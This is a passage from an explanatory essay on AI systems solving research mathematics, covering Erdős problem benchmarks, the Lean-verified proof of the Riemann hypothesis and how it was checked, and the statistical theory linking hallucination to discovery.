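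A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, which is the budget for all 68 attempts divided by two. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by late November, so these scores are slightly out of date.

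The benchmark results may also understate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses standard theorems that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. The benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply another famous open problem, a result mathematicians would value.

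One attempt per conjecture says little about how much the results vary, but Adamczewski and Bloom also made many further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
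| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

On 56 of the other conjectures it made 172 attempts and never succeeded.

The 3% success rate was spread unevenly across the conjectures. Astra solved two of them every time, could sometimes solve three more, and had little or no chance on nearly all the rest. This counts against the idea that results like these are just lucky draws from thousands of attempts. For problems 74 and 126, at least, the luck was in which problems Bloom chose. Astra's attempts on these problems still varied. The six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126.

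The $10,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to the price of the next solution. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, an average of at least $44,000 each. Further attempts at the same conjectures give diminishing returns because the easy ones are already solved. Retrying works well for conjectures like 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have missed a proof that Astra could find. For most of the others, a better model would probably help more than a tenth attempt.

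Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ slightly from what the mathematician meant to ask. Another Google DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The proofs were all valid, but Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine as formal statements belonging to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In one of the remaining cases, the answer depended on what Erdős had meant by "density".

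### How the Riemann proof emerged

The best record of failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis dates from three months before the proof. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function that determine the primes lie on a single vertical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, separate instances that each work from a written brief. They didn't prove the hypothesis either, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

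Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account Claude later wrote from its logs, describes a list of 106 ideas that had survived an earlier session's own tests, presumably from among the 650. (Nobody has independently verified the mathematics in the account.) On rereading the ideas, Claude found that every one was a known theorem in new words, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a finite numerical check or something close to a tautology. The tests were thus lenient enough to pass about one idea in six, though none of those was even a partial proof.

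The second campaign used stricter checks. Mathematicians know of objects that resemble the zeta function but for which the corresponding hypothesis is false. Claude told its subagents to try their arguments on such an object, since an argument that works equally well there must contain a mistake. This test is easy to run, but it can't show that an argument is correct. Claude therefore sent any claimed theorem to other subagents acting as referees, which were told to find the error and could not see one another's reports. One of them found a gap in the argument and proposed a repair.

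Of the 60 subagents, 13 acted as referees or checkers and only two contributed the central ideas. Claude assigned 30 to approaches that failed, although two of those subagents never ran. One of the unsuccessful subagents ran into an obstruction while trying to construct an object that would settle the hypothesis, and twelve hours later Claude used that obstruction as the starting point for the new result. The formula $1/p$ doesn't describe a search like this very well, because it assumes that each attempt starts from scratch.

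The proof came out of a closer collaboration. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of advances starts on 6 October with an announcement by OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised hypothesis. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the dead ends.

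The proof also doesn't show what Claude can do alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, unlike other recent AI results. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage guesses that this is due partly to skill and partly to access to better models and more computing power, but leaves open how much each contributes. The August campaign, in which a non-mathematician mostly sent encouragement, is better evidence of what the model contributes, though it produced a smaller result.

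### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines in a day

Experts could not judge the proof from Alpöge's description. One told Quanta that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Reading the full argument wasn't practical either, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? The Lean community blog answers all four for this proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.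 Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

People had to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, a tiny part of the whole, and computers checked the rest. The earlier arithmetic about independent verifiers applies to using several checkers. Each might have a bug, but programs that different people wrote in different languages are unlikely to share one that lets this proof through. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

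Outside checks supported the proof. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) compiled all 175,187 files on his university's servers and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's standard axioms. He also ran a second kernel, which checked nearly 1.5 million declarations without an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude. Six kernels accepted it the next day after a five-hour run.

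On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Models can be useful for finding errors even if many of their objections are mistaken, because a mathematician can check each objection against the page in question. Establishing that all 940 pages are free of errors takes much more work, and a model's approval would not be enough to show it.

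A Lean certificate doesn't always verify the proof that people read. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. A certificate also doesn't explain the proof. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

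### Which problems suit models

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He argues that models were not yet better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would otherwise have produced a flood of results. He expected the post to date quickly, and OpenAI's October release looks rather like such a flood.

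Gowers noticed that models had used counterexamples to settle nearly all the most famous problems they had solved by then, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. He was cautious about concluding that models are especially good at counterexamples, because they can also prove difficult theorems and it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This means there is a number $N$ beyond which every odd number is such a sum, so one could call $N$ a counterexample to the claim that no such number exists. Nobody would describe it that way, because all the work went into proving something about every odd number larger than $N$.

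Astra's solution to Erdős problem 74 has the same feature. The conjecture was that a network whose linked points must differ in colour can need infinitely many colours and still be as close as one likes to a network that needs only two. Adamczewski and Bloom record a disproof by counterexample, and formally the counterexample is a particular measure of closeness. The hard part was to show that every network that is close by this measure needs at most three colours. The solution to problem 571, by contrast, counts as a proof, but the conjecture asserts that certain networks exist, so much of the task is to construct them. Of Astra's five solutions, perhaps two are mainly constructions (problems 1 and 571) and three are mainly arguments about every object of a certain type. The Riemann proof is also an argument about every object of a certain type. The theory that models mainly find counterexamples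 therefore looks weaker than it did in August.

The early pattern may have had more to do with how easily results could be checked than with what the models were good at. A counterexample is often a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to test, which makes it ideal for generate-and-check. As models got better at writing their arguments in Lean, general proofs became easy to check as well. Subject matter also plays a part. Quanta reports that number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, the fields of most Erdős problems, have been more accessible to models than other areas.

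### When people have to do the checking

First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, tests models on research problems without requiring Lean. For its second round, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own work but never published. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from academic groups produced 39 submissions. Thirty expert referees marked these, two or three per submission, and treated a proof as correct if it had only minor, easily repaired flaws.

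Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five, depending on how borderline cases are counted. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The other three systems therefore solved at most one problem that the best system missed.

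Howlett says these systems are good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques without tiring. In one case a model carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The systems also produced much worthless output, and separating it from the good proofs took between 78 and 117 referee reports. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers would have to repeat all this refereeing for every new system, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom only need to run Comparator again.

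If generating a candidate costs $g$, checking it costs $v$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a verified success costs $(g+v)/p$ on average. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt costs a dollar. If a computer can check each answer for a cent, a success costs about $101. If a specialist has to check each answer at $500, a success costs about $50,000, nearly all of it spent on checking wrong answers. A model that succeeded 70% of the time would reduce that to about $700. When checking is expensive, whether a model is useful therefore depends on its success rate on a single attempt.

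Many people skip the check when it takes too much work, which leaves them with the model's raw error rate. Bloom told Quanta that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI has written the proof, checked it and drafted the text. Some of the proofs may be right, but each would take a specialist a long time to read, and Bloom expects that nobody will read them.

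## The argument that discoveries and falsehoods share a source

A verifier removes a model's false answers only after the model has produced them. Some theorists argue that a model can't avoid producing false answers without also losing its discoveries. A newly discovered theorem and a made-up birthday are both absent from the training data. If the model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones, it will produce both or neither. The argument has a precise mathematical form, which began as an explanation of hallucination and only recently came to cover discovery.

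### Estimating what the training data lacks

The mathematics begins with estimating how likely the next item drawn is to be one that a random sample doesn't already contain. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample.

Suppose a tiny training set has ten statements about birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different person's. Those last three are monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The monofact rate is 3/10, so the estimated chance that an eleventh statement will give a birthday not in the first ten is 30%. Kalai and colleagues call the true chance the missing mass.

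To see why the estimate works, let $p_i$ be the probability that a random statement gives fact $i$, and let $n$ be the number of statements. Fact $i$ appears exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ and never with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. On average, then,

$$\text{monofact rate}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \text{missing mass}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$, and the sums differ by at most $1/n$. The estimate from any one sample will be off by more than that, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

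The monofact rate is a share of statements, not of people, so it is 30% in the example even though three of the five people appear only once. The theorems that use this rate likewise describe a model whose output mentions each subject as often as its training text does. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people will see more errors.

### Why a calibrated model has to guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to language models. They start from a tension between predicting text and stating facts. A phone keyboard helps by suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write about tuna sandwiches. But a model that uses the same probabilities to write about what a named person ate last Tuesday will almost certainly be wrong.

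Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source of its training text.

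Suppose the missing mass is 20%, so that one in five statements from the source would be new to the model. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, because otherwise their total probability would be too low. But the model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

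Formally, let $g(H)$ be the total probability that the model gives to false statements. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\hat\mu-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the monofact rate, $\text{Mis}$ measures the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, so bad data can't fully explain hallucination. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

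If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for birthdays, because its third term, at 99% confidence, is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. That ratio is tiny for lunches, because there are so many wrong combinations of person, food, place and date. But a person has only 364 wrong birthdays, so the term comes to 82 percentage points.

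A later theorem from OpenAI fixes this. It covers questions with one right answer and $w$ wrong ones, and it allows the training data to include answers of "I don't know". With 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\hat\mu-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln n}{\sqrt n}-\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a weaker measure of miscalibration. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training data appear once, and there are 100 million such statements. The second term is then about 0.5 points and the third about 1.5, so a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this to the simple rule that a 20% monofact rate means at least 20% errors. The bound is also close to the best possible, since a calibrated method exists that makes hardly more than 20% errors.

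The theory doesn't explain every invented fact, even among the arbitrary ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to academic papers usually appear many times, on researchers' web pages and in several indexes, so their monofact rate should be low. Yet early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. Something other than missing mass must have caused many of these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title.

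### Generating an answer and judging one

The 2025 and 2026 papers derive these errors from a more general inequality, which compares producing valid responses with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of errors, with sizes $|V|$ and $|E|$. Any language model can take the test by accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of items it misjudges, then

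$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\Delta$$

The proof bounds the model's error probability in two parts. Each error the model accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the accepted errors make up at least as large a share of its output as they do of all errors. When the model rejects valid responses, calibration keeps the total probability of everything it rejects within $\Delta$ of the total in the training text. The valid responses in that group have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must belong to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality, and the factor of two appears because each kind of item makes up only half the test.

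A model that misjudges 10% of the items will therefore have an error rate of at least 20%, minus the corrections. For birthdays that weren't in its training data, the model can judge no better than chance, so its error rate approaches 100%.

Pretraining keeps $\Delta$ small. Suppose the responses above the threshold make up 60% of the training text, but the model assigns them a total probability of only 50%. Raising all of their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made that adjustment by the time it ends.

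The inequality holds whatever causes the misjudgement, and some causes can be fixed. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It reads the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it can't look at the letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D. Correcting the mistake didn't sacrifice any discovery, because none depended on it.

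### Innovation and hallucination

Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Let $U$ be the set of statements missing from the training data. Their measure of innovation, $g(U)$, is the total probability that the model, calibrated or not, assigns to those statements.

One direction of the link is immediate. If all the training data is true, every false statement is outside it, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. For the other direction, let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, each has a probability of at most $K/|U|$, and the expected amount of hallucination is at least

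$$g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

If at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, at least 99.9% of the statements the model adds beyond its training data will be false on average. Das and Srivastava also prove a bound for individual cases. In this example, it guarantees with 95% probability that at least 98% of the added statements are false. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will produce mostly false ones, and if it concentrates on a single statement, there is no reason to expect that statement to be true.

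More training data doesn't change the proportion. Kalai and Vempala's guarantee weakened as the data grew unless they added an assumption, so a large enough training set might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava ruled out that possibility. More data can still help by leaving the model with less to invent.

The paper's definition of truth limits what we can conclude from its result about discovery. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that isn't in Wikipedia is a hallucination, even a correct new proof.

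Das and Srivastava's experiments have the same limitation. They trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. These models predict each word from only the previous one to six words. A person and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The rate of texts that failed this test closely tracked the rate of texts that weren't in the training data. But a text can read like a review without being true, and models this simple can't reason about what they haven't seen. In a second experiment, with 10,000 records of people's birthdays, degrees and jobs, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical, but the facts in those records follow no pattern, so a model could only guess them.

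These results depend mainly on the assumption that statements missing from the training set are equally likely to be true. A training set might contain neither "48,213 is odd" nor "48,213 is even", and under this assumption the two are equally likely. No model could then do better than chance on new statements, however well it reasoned. Kalai and Vempala deliberately excluded facts that follow from rules, which they call systematic, and apply their theorem only to arbitrary facts, like birthdays.

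Both pairs of researchers also consider a weaker assumption, in which an unseen statement can be up to $r$ times as likely to be true as the average one, and the limit rises from $K/|U|$ to $rK/|U|$. The guarantee is strong when reasoning cannot help the model tell which unseen statements are true. But if the model can prove even one of them, that statement is certain to be true, so $r$ must be at least $|U|/K$ and the guarantee disappears.

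### A frontier of plausible statements

Scientific conjectures usually fall between these extremes. A chemist who knows thousands of compounds can't deduce which untried formula will be stable, but some are much more likely to be stable than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues extended the theory with a frontier, $C$, of unseen statements whose probability of being true lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $0<\alpha\le\beta<1$. Statements beyond the frontier are arbitrary, and the assumption of equal likelihood still holds for them.

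Let $g(C)$ be the total probability that a model gives to the frontier. The average chance that one of its frontier statements is true, weighted by how often it makes each one, is

$$\gamma=\sum_{x\in C}\frac{g(x)}{g(C)}\,P(x\text{ is true}\mid\text{training data})$$

On average, true frontier statements get $\gamma\,g(C)$ of the model's probability and false ones get $(1-\gamma)\,g(C)$. Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate:

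$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{falsehoods}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.1$ the ratio is $0.1/0.9$, or one discovery for every nine falsehoods. At $\gamma=0.5$ it is one for one. These figures leave out the falsehoods beyond the frontier. If half of the model's new statements are arbitrary and almost all of those are false, the ratio at $\gamma=0.1$ falls to about one discovery for every nineteen falsehoods.

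Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that models that discover must also hallucinate at a proportional rate. This holds while $\gamma$ is fixed, but $\gamma$ can change. Suppose the frontier has two candidates, one with a 5% chance of being true and one with a 50% chance. A model that proposes the weaker candidate nine times in ten has a $\gamma$ of 0.095 and makes about one discovery for every ten falsehoods. If it speculates just as often but proposes the stronger candidate nine times in ten, $\gamma$ rises to 0.455 and it makes about eight discoveries for every ten falsehoods.

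A developer can reduce falsehoods in two ways, which have opposite effects on discovery. Making a model speculate half as often halves both discoveries and falsehoods. Raising $\gamma$, the share of speculative guesses that are correct, from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the discoveries and cuts the falsehoods by a ninth. The exchange rate between discoveries and falsehoods just reflects the fact that uncertain guesses are sometimes wrong.

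The theory also ignores the computation that reasoning requires. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat statements that the training data settles the same as statements it contains. Strictly, this covers every theorem that follows from known axioms, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is provable. But the hypothesis is still a conjecture to a model that hasn't found the proof. More reasoning can therefore turn an uncertain statement into a certain one without new data.

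### How monofacts limit discovery

Monofacts return in a pair of bounds on the total probability, $g(F\cap C)$, that a model gives to true frontier statements. Discoveries have to come from the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates. The upper bound says that a model can't discover more than the best frontier odds allow on that mass, plus corrections for miscalibration and sample size:

$$g(F\cap C)\;\le\;\beta\left(\hat\mu+\text{Mis}+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

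The lower bound uses the worst odds and subtracts the corrections. It also counts only the share of new statements that land on the frontier, which is $1-\rho$ if $\rho$ is the share that land beyond it:

$$g(F\cap C)\;\ge\;\alpha(1-\rho)\left(\hat\mu-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Both bounds apply to averages over what might be true given the training data, and both rely on the assumption that the model's probabilities separate frontier statements from those in the training data.

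The bounds can be far apart. If the monofact rate is 20%, the frontier odds are between 5% and 30%, and half of all new statements land beyond the frontier, then discoveries make up between 0.5% and 6% of the model's output, ignoring the corrections. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate in practice, so the useful prediction is that, with everything else fixed, more monofacts should mean more discoveries.

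### Experiments in materials and genes

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction on two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the first task, a model had to name a material given its chemical elements, some required properties and a description of its crystal structure that omitted the atoms' identities. Training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public materials database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

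The researchers defined a monofact as a set of elements that appeared only once in the training examples. Water and hydrogen peroxide share the same set, hydrogen and oxygen. The researchers varied the monofact rate across training sets from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the number of examples constant. Each model first trained on 10,000 examples to predict formulas, then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

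In the second task, on gene regulation, the model received a 200-letter DNA sequence and had to propose the single change that would produce a required pattern of activity in three types of human cell. Here a monofact was a sequence that shared no more than 150 letters with any other training example. In both tasks, only an exact match with the recorded answer counted as a discovery, which is strict because a different material might have met the same requirements.

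Both models discovered more as the monofact rate rose, in both tasks and whether they had one attempt or 16. The table shows the share of materials that gpt-oss-20b found at least once in 16 attempts.

| Information given | No monofacts | Half monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain of six or seven points is well outside the margin of error, but the model still found over two thirds as many materials with no monofacts as it did with only monofacts. Some of its ability to find materials must come from its original pretraining, whose monofact rate the researchers didn't control.

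A training set with more one-off examples also covers more combinations of elements, which could itself explain the rise in discovery. To separate the two, Uzunoglu and colleagues built further training sets, each with 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 combinations. Discovery still rose as the monofact rate went from 0% to 40%, so the number of combinations did not cause that rise. How the examples were spread could still have had some effect, because the combinations that weren't monofacts had two examples each at a monofact rate of 0% and six each at 40%.

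The evidence that hallucination also rises with the monofact rate is more mixed. When gpt-oss-20b was tested on held-out materials from the same snapshot as its training data, more monofacts led to more new formulas, both correct and incorrect. On the later snapshot, 98% to 99% of the model's output was new regardless of the monofact rate, and discoveries increased while hallucinations fell as the rate rose.

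Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data. The later materials contain a noticeably different mix of elements, and the theorem covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. That reading of the theorem is fair, but the later snapshot imitates real discovery better, and there the model made more discoveries and fewer errors, as we would expect if $\gamma$ had risen.

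When the researchers ran the second stage for three or five passes over the same examples instead of one, discovery no longer rose with the monofact rate but stayed roughly flat. The extra passes increased discovery at low monofact rates and reduced it at high ones. They also raised calibration error, especially at high monofact rates, which under the theory must happen if miscalibration is to cancel the benefit of more monofacts. Repetition may also lead a model to memorise its examples, which could worsen both calibration and discovery.

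DNA examples with more monofacts generally helped models find materials when the models also trained on materials. Models trained only on DNA found far fewer materials, and the monofact rate of their training data made no difference.

Another test varied how much information the model received about each material. With only the elements, it found 13.9% of the materials in 16 attempts and proposed nearly 14 different formulas on average. With the full description, it found 27.8%. Adding half of a reasoning text that Claude had written with access to the answer raised this to 56.4%. The complete text raised it to 97.3% and reduced the average number of different formulas to 1.4. The last two results illustrate that better information can make a model's guesses both less varied and more accurate, but they don't count as discoveries because the text contained strong hints.

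### Covering everything without making mistakes

A separate line of theory doesn't use probabilities of truth and concerns what a learner can achieve with unlimited examples. An opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list the learner knows. The opponent reveals the strings one by one, and the learner must keep producing valid strings it hasn't yet seen. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable list of languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some method makes only finitely many mistakes.

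This surprised theorists, because in most cases no method can identify the language the opponent picked. A simple example shows how a learner can succeed without identifying it. Suppose the possible languages are the integers from −1 upwards, those from −2 upwards and so on, plus the set of all integers. A learner that always names a positive number it hasn't seen will never be wrong, but it will cover only part of the language because it never produces a negative number.

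Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this loss of breadth is unavoidable for most lists of languages. For those lists, no learner in a large class, which includes models that predict one token at a time, can eventually cover everything valid and nothing else. In the example, the opponent shows numbers from −50 upwards until the learner stops including −51. If the learner never stops, it keeps making mistakes when the language ends at −50. Once it stops, the opponent reveals −51 and repeats the process with −52. Over time the opponent reveals all the whole numbers, and the learner keeps leaving some out.

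Examples of invalid strings remove the difficulty. If the learner has already seen −50 and is told that −51 is not in the language, it can determine exactly where the language ends. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, a learner can achieve full coverage without mistakes for any countable list of languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could work this way.

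Since breadth and accuracy conflict here, a learner might gain breadth by accepting more mistakes. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* by letting a learner make mistakes forever, as long as they stay below some fraction of its output. Tolerating mistakes makes some lists of languages learnable that otherwise wouldn't be, but for any fraction, some list requires at least that rate of error.

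But allowing more mistakes doesn't always let a learner cover more of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a list for which a learner can make only finitely many mistakes while covering a vanishing share of the language. No learner can guarantee covering more than a vanishing share, even if every string it produces is allowed to be wrong. For another list, the opponent can keep any learner from ever producing a valid string.

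Those lists are uncountable, so they must include languages with no finite description. For countable lists, Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed that a learner can cover half the language while making only finitely many mistakes. No learner can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. The conflict that Kalavasis and colleagues found therefore depends on requiring complete coverage. None of these results gives the number of examples a learner would need, which could exceed any real training set.

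### Where the premises fail

Kalai and Vempala didn't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI lists that claim among common misconceptions. There are at least four ways to reject the argument, each denying a different premise.

The argument doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, because unseen statements about them aren't all equally likely to be true. A model that has learned arithmetic can say that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen the comparison. Mathematical discoveries ultimately follow from rules too, although the search for them involves many guesses. In August, Claude tried hundreds of ideas on the Riemann hypothesis. Most were frontier statements that were unlikely to be true, but Claude could use mathematical rules to reject them.

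Abstaining can prevent hallucination, but it breaks the calibration that the argument assumes. A model that answers from a database of known answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because it gives unseen statements far less probability than they have in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". A model can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense that its confidence matches its accuracy, and it needs this to abstain at the right times.

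However, the database model never discovers anything. Whether abstention reduces discoveries depends on which answers a model withholds. If it abstains at random, it loses discoveries and falsehoods in equal proportion. If it withholds its least likely guesses, $\gamma$ rises among the rest, though the model still loses any withheld guesses that would have been correct.

With retrieval, a model can look things up before answering, so it isn't limited to its training data. A birthday that appeared once in training, or never, may be easy to find on the web. Das and Srivastava suggest treating everything the model can retrieve as part of what it has seen, which shrinks the missing mass. The same argument then applies to whatever remains. A search can't find a theorem that nobody has proved, so retrieval mainly removes falsehoods about known facts and leaves the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods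 at the frontier largely unchanged. It can help there indirectly by supplying evidence that some conjectures are more likely to be true than others.

Even if all the premises about the model are true, people need not receive its raw output, because the output can be checked first. At $\gamma=0.1$, the model produces one discovery for every nine falsehoods. A verifier that accepts every true statement and 1% of false ones changes that to about eleven discoveries for every falsehood. But the model is still as error-prone as before, and someone has to check ten candidates per discovery. When each candidate is a new material that a laboratory must make and measure, checking may cost more than the discovery is worth, and then the only real remedy is a model with a higher $\gamma$.

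## Whether creativity and accuracy can be raised separately

A model whose speculative guesses were right more often would make more discoveries and fewer false statements. The position paper *Reframing Hallucination* argues that developers currently suppress the random exploration that innovation needs by rigidly minimising departures from known facts. If so, any method that cuts hallucination should make a model less original. Several teams have tested this, though with measures of creativity that do not closely resemble scientific discovery.

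### How researchers measure creativity

Psychologists distinguish convergent thinking, which is finding a correct solution within given limits, from divergent thinking, which is coming up with many different ideas. Some tests of divergent thinking don't involve truth. In the Divergent Association Task, for instance, test-takers list words that are as unrelated as possible and are scored on how far apart the meanings are.

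A discovery has to be both new and true. A chemist gains little from a hundred unusual formulas if none of the compounds is stable. To measure how many more falsehoods come with each additional discovery, a study therefore has to assess novelty and truth in the same output, and few studies do.

Some studies measure usefulness instead of accuracy. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights to favour divergent thinking and tests it on unusual uses for everyday objects. Even before the adjustment, uses rated more original tended to be rated less useful (correlation −0.49). The adjustment made the answers more novel and less useful. This is a real trade-off, but it doesn't show a loss of accuracy, because an impractical use for an object isn't a factual error.

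### A trade-off between layers

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence that creativity and error rise together. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next word. To compare layers, the study also took answers from earlier ones. It gave four Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), questions with several correct answers, and sampled 50 responses to each at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. It measured creativity as the number of different correct answers among the 50, and hallucination as the share of the 50 that were wrong.

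Layers that did better on creativity tended to hallucinate more. The paper shows this in plots and gives no single effect size, so it's hard to say how many more errors come with each extra correct answer.

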